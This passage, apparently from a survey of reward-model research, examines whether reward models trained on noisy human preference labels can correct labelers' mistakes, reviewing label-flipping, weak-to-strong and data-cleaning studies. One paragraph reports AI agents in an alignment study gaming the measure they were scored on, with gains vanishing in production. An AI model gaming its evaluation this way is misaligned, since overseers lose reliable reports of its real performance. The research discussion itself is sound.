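The argument for averaging as the only explanation is that it needs few assumptions and leaves little unexplained. The chess networks had no earlier knowledge of chess, GPT-2 could not have known the fictional facts, and Goldberg's models were only sets of 11 weights. If the summarization labelers made independent mistakes 20% of the time, averaging with ideal features could make a reward model nearly perfect. The 6.7B model's estimated accuracy was only 78% to 84%, which is within what averaging could achieve.

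But averaging out labeling errors takes enough examples, and this is the best argument that pretrained knowledge contributes. A network with random initial weights would have to learn to read from OpenAI's roughly 65,000 comparisons before it could recognize an invented fact. Zhang and colleagues drew their training games from a database of about a billion, and the GPT-2 model had already been trained on English text before it was trained on 10 million paragraphs. Neither experiment shows that a model could do without pretraining when its dataset is as small as OpenAI's.

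Earlier training can help a reward model in two ways. It can supply features, such as one that detects invented facts, while the labels determine whether those features raise or lower an output's score. It can also supply the judgment itself, so that the model scores an accurate summary above an inaccurate one even though most labels on similar pairs favor the inaccurate one. Features are enough to explain how a reward model can be more accurate than a single labeler. But the model can correct a mistake that most labelers make on a whole class of pairs only if it keeps its earlier judgment after training on their labels.

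The Bradley–Terry loss pushes each score gap toward the labelers' overall split, so if the network can recognize the kind of pair that most labelers get wrong, more labels will move it toward their mistake. More data reduces random errors but may also gradually erase correct judgments the model started with.

### A larger model trained on the same labels

In the summarization study, the 1.3B and 6.7B reward models learned from the same labels, but the larger one agreed with researchers about 6 percentage points more often. The labels can't explain the difference, but the larger model's greater knowledge might.

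The difference is uncertain. If the two rates are independent, its standard error is about 6 points, as large as the difference. The 5-point rise in agreement with labelers is more precisely measured, with a standard error of about 2.7 points.

Even a large and certain difference would not show that the bigger model corrects its labelers' shared mistakes, because better features also improve denoising. Suppose one summary in each pair invents a fact, and labelers choose the accurate summary 70% of the time. A small model's internal feature identifies the accurate summary in 80% of pairs, and a large model's does so in 95%. If all these errors are independent, both models learn to trust the feature:

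| | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses the accurate summary | 80% | 95% |
| Agrees with a labeler | 62% | 68% |

Both models are more accurate than the labelers, and the large model is 15 points more accurate than the other. Most of the labels in this example are right, so neither result required correcting a mistake that most labelers make.

Better features can make a model of a person's judgments more accurate than the person. Dawes describes an old study in which 43 loan officers predicted which companies would go bankrupt, and 77% of the officers were more accurate than the models of their own judgments. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios used as inputs, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and rebuilt the models from the same judgments. Of the new models, 72% were more accurate than the officers.

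Larger models also don't always have better features. When Charikar and colleagues initially trained two networks on little data, the smaller one learned better features. Similarly, the 6.7B reward model was worse than the 1.3B model at preferring a post's title to the same title written twice.

If a larger model overrules its labelers' shared mistakes, its agreement with researchers should rise on those pairs while its agreement with labelers falls. If it is instead better at denoising, both should rise. Both rose in the summarization study, and the largest model in Anthropic's chatbot study also agreed best with the crowdworkers on the 320 test pairs. These results fit better denoising, but overall agreement rates could hide a small group of pairs on which the larger model rightly overruled its labelers. Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose can look for such pairs directly, because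 the researchers know which labels are wrong.

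## Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Researchers can measure how much a reward model depends on accurate labels by corrupting some of its training labels. They take an existing set of comparisons, swap the preferred and rejected outputs in a known share of the pairs, and train a reward model on the result. They then test it on held-out pairs with unaltered labels. Because the researchers choose which labels to flip, they can make the errors random or systematic.

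### Random flips

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) ran this experiment on four public datasets: Anthropic's chatbot comparisons, votes from Chatbot Arena, a set of safer and less safe responses called PKU-SafeRLHF, and UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. Their reward models had 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They conclude that accuracy is unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong.

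"Unaffected" is too strong a description of reward models trained on corrupted labels. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their best accuracy, and the worst kept 79%. But random guessing would also keep much of that accuracy, because it is right half the time. If the best accuracy was 70%, a model that keeps 90% of it is right 63% of the time, so its lead over guessing has shrunk from 20 points to 13. A model that keeps 79% is right only about 55% of the time.

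The models also became less confident as Shen and colleagues flipped more labels. The predicted probabilities moved toward 50% but mostly didn't cross it, as the theory of random noise would suggest. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the models had been overconfident before.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the loss of confidence in more detail on Anthropic's dataset, using 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. One reward model was built on DeBERTa, a network with 86 million parameters, and the other on Gemma, a language model with 2 billion. These are the smaller model's results, averaged over five training runs:

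| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost | Test pairs on which the model's choice changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Flipping half the labels leaves no information in them and reduces accuracy to chance, so the model must have started at about 67%. With 10% flipped, its choice changed on about 11 of every 100 pairs. Roughly 6 of those changes were from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, so accuracy hardly moved.

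The score margin, the average amount by which the preferred response outscores the rejected one, fell much faster. It halved when Wu flipped 16.3% ± 0.4% of the labels for the smaller model and 32.6% ± 3.2% for the larger one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, flipping 25% of the labels would at least halve every score gap if the model fitted its labels exactly. The smaller model's result is consistent with that, but the larger model kept more of its margin than the formula allows.

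Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but the two models also differ in design. By contrast, Shen and colleagues' basic 7B model kept a smaller share of its accuracy than their 350-million-parameter model on all four datasets. Larger networks may memorize flipped labels more easily.

Random errors also made the scores depend more on length. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no labels flipped to 0.29 with 30% flipped. With 50% flipped, the model still tended to rank longer responses higher (a rank correlation of 0.39), although its labels no longer favored longer responses. Noise may therefore make a reward model rely more on superficial features, as well as making it less certain.

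Wu then tested whether the damage matters in best-of-N, a method in which a reward model selects among outputs. A Gemma model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked its highest-scoring response from groups of up to 64, and the uncorrupted model scored the pick. Selection improved that score by 0.335 when no labels were flipped and by almost nothing when 50% were.

The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization, but it would happen with any scores, since the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of 4. The test measures agreement with the uncorrupted reward model, which may disagree with people about which response is best.

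### The test labels contain errors too

Test labels that weren't deliberately corrupted can still be wrong. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only 63% of the time, and Wu infers from this that 10% to 15% of the dataset's labels are wrong. That estimate looks low, because if crowdworkers and researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, 63% agreement means that each group is wrong about a quarter of the time.

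These errors affect whether the model appears to beat its labels. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, the remaining 70% still matched the originals, while the smaller model matched the original test labels only about 63% of the time. By that measure, it was less accurate than the labels it learned from. The comparison reverses if a quarter of the original labels, in both training and test sets, are wrong at random:

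| | No labels flipped | 30% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training labels that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Model's measured accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Model's true accuracy | 85% | 76% |

The model beats its training labels by 10 points without flipped labels and by 16 with them. But these margins depend heavily on assuming that the original errors are random, because the calculation counts any mistakes the model shares with the crowdworkers as correct.

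Wu also tested how firmly people hold such preferences. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, each judged 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's test set. After four of these choices, Wu showed participants the response they had rejected, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them why it was better.

Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, but the next page instead showed a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised that response as "specific and accurate".

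The experiment suggests that many preferences between chatbot responses are weak, but it doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong. The second page showed only one response, so participants had to remember the other. In about a third of the swaps, their explanation described the response they had really chosen, which suggests that they remembered it without noticing the substitution. Ordinary labeling sites also don't swap people's choices.

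Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is a better indication of label quality. Some of the disagreement may reflect different ideas of what makes a response good, but agreement this low gives little reason to assume the original labels are correct.

### Flipping close pairs and clear pairs

Wu tested whether errors do more damage on some pairs than on others by flipping 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the largest score margins or on those with the smallest. Flipping the largest-margin pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while flipping the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. The smaller model's choice changed on 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second, which is almost as many as when Wu flipped half of all labels at random.

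Wu's explanation is that reward models learn disproportionately from pairs of similar quality. Gooding and Mansoor's work on summaries offers some support, since they thought models learn finer distinctions from such pairs.

But the size of the effect is surprising. Labelers are nearly evenly split on a close pair, so reversing its label should mislead the model only slightly. Reversing the label on a clear pair contradicts a strong preference, and under the Bradley–Terry loss it also pushes the score gap harder in the wrong direction. Wu doesn't specify which model's margins determined the sorting, or how it handled pairs where that model disagreed with the label. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

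*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with a more natural source of errors, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. An error is nearly as likely as a correct label when two outputs have close scores, and rare when their scores are far apart. Noise changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Reward models of different sizes still followed the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels, although less tightly. Labels on close pairs still favored the better output on average, whereas Wu reversed every pair selected. Frequent errors on close pairs may therefore do little harm as long as they don't consistently favor the worse output.

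### The same error rate with different errors

Burns and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the pattern of errors matters. They started with correct labels for a range of language tasks and flipped just enough of them to match the error rate of a particular weak model. They chose which labels to flip in several ways:

- at random
- on the longest prompts, or on the shortest
- on the examples where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
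- on the examples that this strong model got right most confidently, a pattern designed to work against the student

Experiments have compared student models trained on deliberately corrupted labels with students trained on a weak model's own labels, mistakes included. The results varied widely even though every set had the same share of wrong labels. Students did well when the wrong labels were chosen at random. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will outperform its labels.

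In a simpler experiment, Burns and colleagues made sure that the student could copy its supervisor perfectly. They used a language model to turn science questions into lists of numerical features. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of the features, while the student could use all of them. They then trained the student on three kinds of labels:

| Labels | Result |
| --- | --- |
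| The supervisor's answers | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| Correct answers with the same number of random flips | Substantially more accurate than the labels |
| The supervisor's answers with random flips added | About as accurate as the supervisor |

The last row distinguishes between the two explanations for a model's success. The student was more accurate than the labels it saw because it averaged out the added flips. But it improved only to about the level of the supervisor, whose systematic errors it had learned. A reward model that beats individual labelers could likewise be averaging out their random errors while learning their systematic ones.

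Li and Cai's theory helps explain why equal error rates can lead to such different results. A linear student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 when it cannot represent their largest errors and 6 when it can.

### How students come to learn a supervisor's errors

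A strong student trained on a weak model's labels often gets better at first and then worse. When the gap between the two models was large, Burns and colleagues saw the student's accuracy start to fall well before it had finished one pass through the training data. So the decline was not just due to the student memorizing wrong labels on examples it had already seen.

This is likely because the student already has most of the knowledge it needs. Most labels are right, so a few examples are enough to show it which task to perform, and it starts to answer better than its supervisor. But the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern, like those of the rule that labeled film reviews by the words "incredible" and "horrible". With more examples, the student can learn this pattern too and repeat the mistakes on new examples.

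Random errors follow no pattern, so a student can memorize them one by one, but that doesn't help it predict the label of a new example. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training. Errors on the longest prompts had the opposite effect, and students learned them much faster than they learned a weak model's errors, probably because length is easy to detect.

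Stopping training at the best point would have raised the performance gap recovered on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point required correct labels. In reward modeling, combining this early stopping with extra training on the text of the responses raised the performance gap recovered from the usual 10% or so to 30–40%.

Burns and colleagues also made copying as easy as possible by adding the weak model's answer to the end of each question. The average performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Reward models could have the same problem, because language models learn from human writing and may predict people's errors more easily than a small model's. Larger students in the main experiments copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but Burns and colleagues caution that this may not hold when the supervisors are people.

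Students can also learn not to copy wrong labels. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards a student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. For the weakest supervisor and strongest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. The method depends on the student's initial answers being good. If the student started with the same errors as its supervisor, the extra term would reinforce them.

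### Replications with open models

Later studies have repeated the basic experiment with publicly available models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks, and trained the students with the loss that rewards confidence. On average, supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, students trained on their labels 82.5%, and the same students trained on correct labels 86.3%. Training on the supervisors' labels therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the supervisors and the students trained on correct labels.

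Goel and colleagues also looked at the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a strong model trained on correct labels got right. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9% of these correctly. A perfect copy of the supervisor would have scored zero, so the students were not just copying it. They also answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the strong model got wrong, so they had learned something from the supervisor too.

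Student models improved more on tasks where their mistakes initially differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor. If the same holds for people, a reward model will correct its labelers' mistakes least where its earlier training gave it the same misconceptions they have.

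Tests on preference data have been less consistent. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods on a chat dataset and recovered 23% of the gap. AI agents then raised this to 97% in five more days. The agents searched heavily for methods that score well on that one dataset, and Anthropic acknowledges that they sometimes gamed the measure in unexpected ways. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production.

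In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Llama and Qwen reward models on six preference datasets. They trained a small reward model on half of each dataset, had it relabel the other half, and trained a larger one on the new labels. With ordinary training, the larger model beat the smaller one in 9 of 12 cases. Its results ranged from 3.1 points below the smaller model's to 4.9 points above.

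In 5 of the 12 cases, the larger model also did better when trained on the small model's labels than on the dataset's original ones. Most of these leads were under a point, and the largest was about 1.6. They could be chance, or the small model may have averaged out some of the random errors in the original labels, giving the larger model cleaner ones to learn from. Both models could still share any systematic errors in the original labels, and the test labels would not reveal them.

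In Le and colleagues' experiments, the larger model also beat the smaller one in 22 of 24 tests on datasets it had not trained on. That is more encouraging than their emphasis on how poorly these gains transfer to other datasets suggests. The larger model fell an average of 6.4 points short of a model trained directly on the new dataset's original labels, but 5.2 of those points come from the change of dataset, which also hurts models trained on original labels. Only about 1.2 points come from using a weak model's labels.

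Le and colleagues reduced the second loss to about 0.2 points by penalizing the larger model when its internal representations moved too far from where they were before training. With this penalty, the larger model beat the smaller one in 11 of the 12 tests on the original dataset and tied in the other. This fits the idea that training on weak labels can erase useful earlier knowledge. They scored every model against the datasets' own labels, so the result doesn't show that the model corrected mistakes that human labelers share.

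## Using reward models to find labelers' mistakes

If a reward model is more accurate than the labels it learned from, many of the labels it disagrees with should be labelers' mistakes. Researchers can test this on ordinary data by training a reward model, flipping the labels it most strongly disagrees with, and training a new model on the result. If most of the flipped labels were wrong, the new model should judge better than the first.

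Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 75% of labels are right, the reward model is right on 85% of pairs, and the labelers' errors are independent of the model's. Out of 1,000 pairs, the model disagrees with the label on 325. The label is wrong in about 212 of these and the model in about 113, so about 65% of the disputed labels are mistakes. Flipping all 325 raises the share of correct labels from 75% to 85%.

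The new figure is 85% because flipping every label the model disagrees with replaces the labels with the model's choices. This improves the data only if the model was already more accurate than the labels. Flipping only the labels it disagrees with most strongly can still improve the data with a less accurate model, because the model only has to be right on more than half of those.

### Ranking labels by the scores of ten models

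In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried this on about 170,000 of Anthropic's chatbot comparisons. They set aside a tenth for validation and trained ten reward models on the rest. Each started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but received the comparisons in a different random order.

For each pair, the researchers subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's and averaged this gap over the ten models. In one pair, where a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine, one response asked about the type of running and the other about the type of program. The average gap was only 0.0027. For about 25% of the training pairs the average gap was negative, so on average the models favored the response the labeler had rejected, even though they had trained on that label.

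The 25% is the share of training labels that the models together failed to reproduce. It is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because worse models would have failed on more. It is also close to what Anthropic's own results suggest, since its largest reward model matched crowdworkers on about 72% of new pairs.

As an outside check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, then sorted the pairs by average gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the crowdworkers' labels in the highest group, 54.4% where the gap was near zero, and 16.4% in the lowest group. The lowest group is only about 3% of the validation set. If agreement rises steadily from that group to the pairs with gaps near zero, GPT-4 would disagree with roughly 65% of all labels with negative gaps.

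The researchers then ranked the training data by gap, split it into tenths, and trained a separate reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set. When the researchers flipped the labels in those tenths and retrained, accuracy clearly improved, though they show the gain only as curves.

That improvement would be likely even if the flagged labels had been right. Labels rank lowest when they contradict the pattern in the rest of the data. The validation labels come from the same crowdworkers and mostly follow that pattern, so training on the flagged labels should lower validation accuracy and flipping them should raise it.

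When reward models were trained on the full dataset, ordinary training did better than training with flipped labels on the crowdworkers' validation labels. Flipping gave steadier and generally better results when the models were tested against GPT-4's labels, or on the pairs where GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agreed. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training overfits to noise. But memorized noise doesn't help a model predict new labels, so ordinary training has probably taught it something the crowdworkers have in common, which could be a shared mistake or just a preference that GPT-4 lacks.

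The researchers also used the improved reward models, some of which used flipped labels, to train chatbots. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the chatbots improved clearly on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and less on ordinary requests. People agreed with GPT-4's judgments 91% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (93%). This supports using GPT-4 to compare chatbots, but it isn't evidence that the flagged labels were wrong, because these people didn't review them.

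### Flipping labels or removing them

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) flipped labels on a larger scale in *RLTHF*, which is mainly about saving labor by asking people to label only the pairs that an AI labeler probably got wrong. To prepare their data, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label it disagreed with. They flipped 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data and 20% in OpenAI's summarization data.

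The researchers then trained some language models on the original labels and others on the flipped labels, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each model's outputs with those of the same model before preference training, on 4,000 prompts per dataset. Flipping labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% for dialogue and from 59.4% to 60.2% for summaries. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the gain is clear for dialogue but could easily be chance for summaries. OpenAI had closely supervised the labelers for the summary dataset, which may have left fewer mistakes to correct.

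Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues infer that flipping labels corrected more errors than it introduced, and they treat the flipped labels as correct in all their other experiments. One of their main results is that a reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on dialogue with only 6% of the human labels, but this accuracy is agreement with a set of labels, some of which another reward model had flipped.

A control experiment in the same study suggests that a reward model can correct few labeling mistakes by itself. The researchers started with labels from GPT-4o mini and retrained a reward model for five rounds, each time using its scores to choose better training data. Without any labels from the dataset, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% on dialogue and from 74.7% to 75.2% on summaries. With a small batch of dataset labels in each round, it reached 87.7% and 83.7%. An AI labeler's mistakes are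 probably more consistent than a crowd's, so the reward model can average out fewer of them.

Flipping did worse in a broader comparison. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data, including a version of the ranking method that used eight reward models. For that method, they tried cleaning 10% to 40% of the labels and reported the best result. Another method flagged a label when most of six publicly available reward models disagreed with it. The table shows the scores a separate reward model gave the resulting chatbots, where higher is better.

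| Treatment of labels | Anthropic dialogue | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Lowest-ranked flipped | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Lowest-ranked removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Flagged by most of six models, flipped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Flagged by most of six models, removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |

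Flipping the lowest-ranked labels lowered the score on three datasets and made no difference on the fourth. Removing labels flagged by a majority of the six models gave the best score on all four. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Flipping can't fix such pairs, and some of the other flagged labels were correct.

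Deleting flagged labels also loses very little compared with flipping them. If 65% of flagged labels are wrong, flipping them all makes 65% of them right. By the earlier rule for random errors, each flipped label is then worth (1 − 2 × 0.35)², or 9%, of an error-free label. Deletion avoids the harm the flipped labels could do if their remaining errors follow a pattern.

Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best, which they say matches the known amount of noise in Anthropic's dataset. But for that figure they cite Wang and colleagues, who found that ten reward models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Yeh and Li treat this disagreement as an error rate, although nobody checked the labels. Their own results also don't show a clear optimum. On Anthropic's data, removing the lowest-ranked 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of labels gave scores of 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06.

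### How flipping can entrench a shared mistake

The main objection to these experiments is that they are circular. A reward model flags labels as wrong, and the evidence that those labels are wrong often comes from another model with similar training.

In the earlier example, 60% of labelers prefer a response with a dead link, so the reward model always picks it. Over 100 such pairs, the model flags the 40 correct labels as mistakes. Flipping those labels makes all 100 wrong. A new model trained on the flipped labels will match them more accurately than the first model matched the originals, and with larger score gaps. An AI judge that cannot open links may well prefer the new model's choices too.

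If labelers had instead recognized the better response in 60 pairs and made mistakes on the other 40, the model would also flag 40 labels, and flipping them would make all 100 correct. The scores look the same in both cases, so someone has to open the links to tell the cases apart.

A reward model can misjudge labels if it has learned the labelers' mistakes. One way to address this is to use reward models trained on other data, which are less likely to have learned the same mistakes. Another is to ask people to review the flagged labels.

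### A human review of flagged labels

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's labels with the choices of a committee of eight high-scoring public reward models. All eight models disagreed with the label in 7.1% of cases, and five to seven disagreed in another 18.7%. The committee was not fully independent, because at least four of the models had trained partly on Anthropic's data.

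Some of the labels that all eight models rejected look plainly wrong. For example, one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the crowdworker preferred a response that suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needed over one that suggested a dog bed and toys.

The researchers sampled 40 pairs from each of four levels of committee agreement for the review. Three people judged every pair and explained their reasons. They could choose one response, or say that both were good or both were bad. The reviewers supported a label more often when more of the committee supported it.

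Yeh and colleagues then looked at pairs where all eight models and most of the reviewers rejected the original label. They classed 64% of these as clear labeling mistakes. In another 18%, the disagreement arose from subjective questions or from different criteria and thresholds. In the remaining 18%, both responses were harmful, false or irrelevant.

The 64% excludes pairs on which the reviewers did not agree with the committee, so it overstates how often a flagged label is a clear mistake. The published percentages match 21 mistakes in 33 pairs. If those are the counts, the reviewers rejected 33 of the 40 labels that the whole committee rejected, and 21 of the 40, or about half, were clear mistakes, with a standard error of about 8 points. Half of the 7.1% is less than 4% of the dataset, although there are presumably more mistakes among the labels that only some of the models rejected.

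This is the best evidence that reward models can find real labeling mistakes, since people confirmed many of them and gave reasons. But the reviewers, like the original crowdworkers, worked from loose definitions of helpful and harmless. They are much more likely to notice a careless choice, like the one about the dog, than a subtle falsehood that fooled the crowdworker.

Many of the pairs that a reward model flags contain no labeling mistake. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), which describes a cleaned version of Anthropic's data, has a category for "vague" pairs, where even human evaluators struggle to tell which response is better. Flipping the label on such a pair is as arbitrary as keeping it. Other disagreements reflect real differences in what people want.

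Yeh and colleagues used the review to design a more selective cleaning method. It flips the labels that all eight models reject, removes pairs about harmlessness where only one to three models support the label, and keeps everything else. On 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged a chatbot trained on the cleaned data to be at least as good as one trained on the original data.

They also report that accuracy rose from 72% when a model was trained and tested on the original data to 83% when both were done on the cleaned data. Most of that gain could come from the change in test data. Out of every 100 pairs, the method flips the labels of about 7 and removes about 8. If a model had disagreed with all 7 original labels and with half of the 8 removed, its accuracy would rise from 72% to about 82% without any change in its choices.

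### Estimating an error probability for each pair

Newer methods train without first sorting labels into right and wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the earlier formula for random flips but gives each pair its own flip probability, estimated from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the difference between the responses' scores. Long or unpredictable text may be harder to judge, which makes labeling mistakes more likely.

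A pair counts for less in training as its estimated flip probability rises toward 50%, and for nothing at exactly 50%. Above 50%, training pushes the model toward the response the labeler rejected.

Labels alone can't determine both the preference and the flip probability. Suppose 30% of labels on some kind of pair favor response A. Labelers may prefer A 30% of the time and never flip a label, or they may prefer it 80% of the time and flip 83% of their labels. Both produce the same labels, so the choice between them depends on the method's assumptions about where flips occur. Xu, Ye and colleagues also attribute flips mainly to outside causes such as distraction. Their framework counts a sincere mistake as a true preference.

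*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds the possibility that a pair is a tie. During training, the method compares the language model with a frozen copy of the starting model to measure how far it has moved toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. It then divides a weight among keeping the label, flipping it, and treating the pair as a tie. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, the method beat ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

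In an experiment with a small model, the average win rate fell from 59.0% to 51.6% when labels could not be flipped. Yeh and Li found that flipping labels generally worked worse than removing them, but they flipped labels fully and only once. Cho and colleagues make weaker corrections when the evidence is unclear and revise them throughout training, which may explain the difference.

A model that corrects its own training labels could reinforce its early mistakes. To limit this risk, the method begins with ordinary DPO and introduces corrections gradually, so only 1.9% of the total correction weight falls in the first fifth of training. Cho and colleagues tested this safeguard by flipping 20% of the labels. A randomly chosen flipped label received a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen untouched one 73% of the time. Extending the ordinary DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training hardly changed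 that figure, so early corrections don't seem to explain the result.

The flip weight averaged 0.47 on the deliberately flipped labels and 0.20 on the untouched ones. There were four times as many untouched labels, so they received about 62% of the total flip weight. Some of them were probably wrong already, but the method evidently also gives flip weight to many correct labels.

On 8,000 pairs with their original labels, the flip weight also helped predict where another reward model would disagree with the label. Cho and colleagues call that model independent, but it comes from the same work as the model that judged most of their win rates. They caution that a label with a high flip weight is not necessarily wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they also used as a judge, preferred their method to ordinary DPO on 57% of 200 prompts, only a quarter of a point more often than it preferred the closest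 competitor. They made a comparison with human disagreement only for the tie weight, which averaged 0.081 where people agreed unanimously and 0.100 where most of them called the pair a tie.

### Who checked the flagged labels

| Study | Labels flagged | Check on those labels | Share found wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 25% of dialogue labels | GPT-4, on the 500 lowest-ranked validation pairs | GPT-4 disagreed with 84% |
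| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues | 25% of dialogue and 20% of summarization labels | None | Unknown |
| Yeh and colleagues | 7% of dialogue labels, rejected by all eight models | Three people, on 40 pairs | Probably about half were clear mistakes |
| Yeh and Li | Varies by method | Informal reading of small samples | Not measured |
| Cho and colleagues | A weight for every label | Another reward model | Unknown |

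Only one of these studies had people systematically review the flagged labels, and none checked the labels against verified answers. In a stronger audit, experts would open the links and check the facts in a few hundred flagged pairs, without knowing which response the reward model preferred. With 400 pairs, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points.

The audit would also need a sample of labels that the model did not flag, because reviewing only the flagged ones would miss any mistake the model had learned from the labelers. In the dead-link example, the model flags the 40 correct labels and none of the 60 wrong ones.

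## Errors that labelers share

Researchers can find mistakes that a reward model shares with its labelers by reading outputs closely or by using questions with known answers. Studies using each method have found shared preferences that can lead labelers to choose the worse output. It is harder to establish how these preferences affect a reward model, and for many pairs of outputs it isn't clear that the labelers were wrong.

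### A taste for copied sentences

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the project that preceded its summarization study, OpenAI found that labelers shared a preference for copied text. Labelers hired through Scale AI chose the best of four summaries. OpenAI told them to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but not copying. After training on 60,000 of their choices, the summarizer mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

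The researchers compared it with a second summarizer, which had learned from human-written summaries before training on labels. The researchers themselves judged the accuracy of 30 summaries from each.

| | Trained on labels only | Trained on human summaries, then labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole sentences copied, Reddit posts | 71% | 6% |
| Whole sentences copied, news articles | 98% | 30% |
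| Accurate summaries, Reddit posts | 26 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries, news articles | 29 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Labelers' preference, Reddit posts | 80% | 20% |
| Labelers' preference, news articles | 74% | 26% |

Labelers strongly preferred the summarizer that copied, and they may have been right, since it was far more accurate. But accuracy doesn't fully explain their choices. They also preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, and they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summaries even more often (97% and 89%).

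The researchers suspect that some labelers mainly checked for copying because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. They acknowledge a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted the model to learn and the quality the labelers evaluated. The preference for copying was probably partly justified, because OpenAI's later study found faults in many of the human-written news summaries. Taking the majority choice of three labelers for each comparison didn't remove this preference.

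The summarizer copied the first three words of 28% of Reddit posts, but of only 0.2% of posts that opened with a greeting such as "hello". These figures describe the summarizer, so they are only indirect evidence of what the reward model had learned. The language model already avoided copying greetings before it had trained on any labels, so the researchers could not establish that the reward model judged when copying was a bad idea instead of simply rewarding it.

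### Assertive wording hides factual errors

Copied text tends to be accurate, but a confident tone is a less reliable sign of accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by giving language models hidden instructions about how to sound. One instruction asked for authoritative and persuasive responses, and another for cautious and uncertain ones. Some crowdworkers from Prolific rated the responses' overall quality, while others marked whether each response contained particular kinds of error. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

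Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. They missed more errors in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious responses had more errors than responses written without any instruction about tone, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

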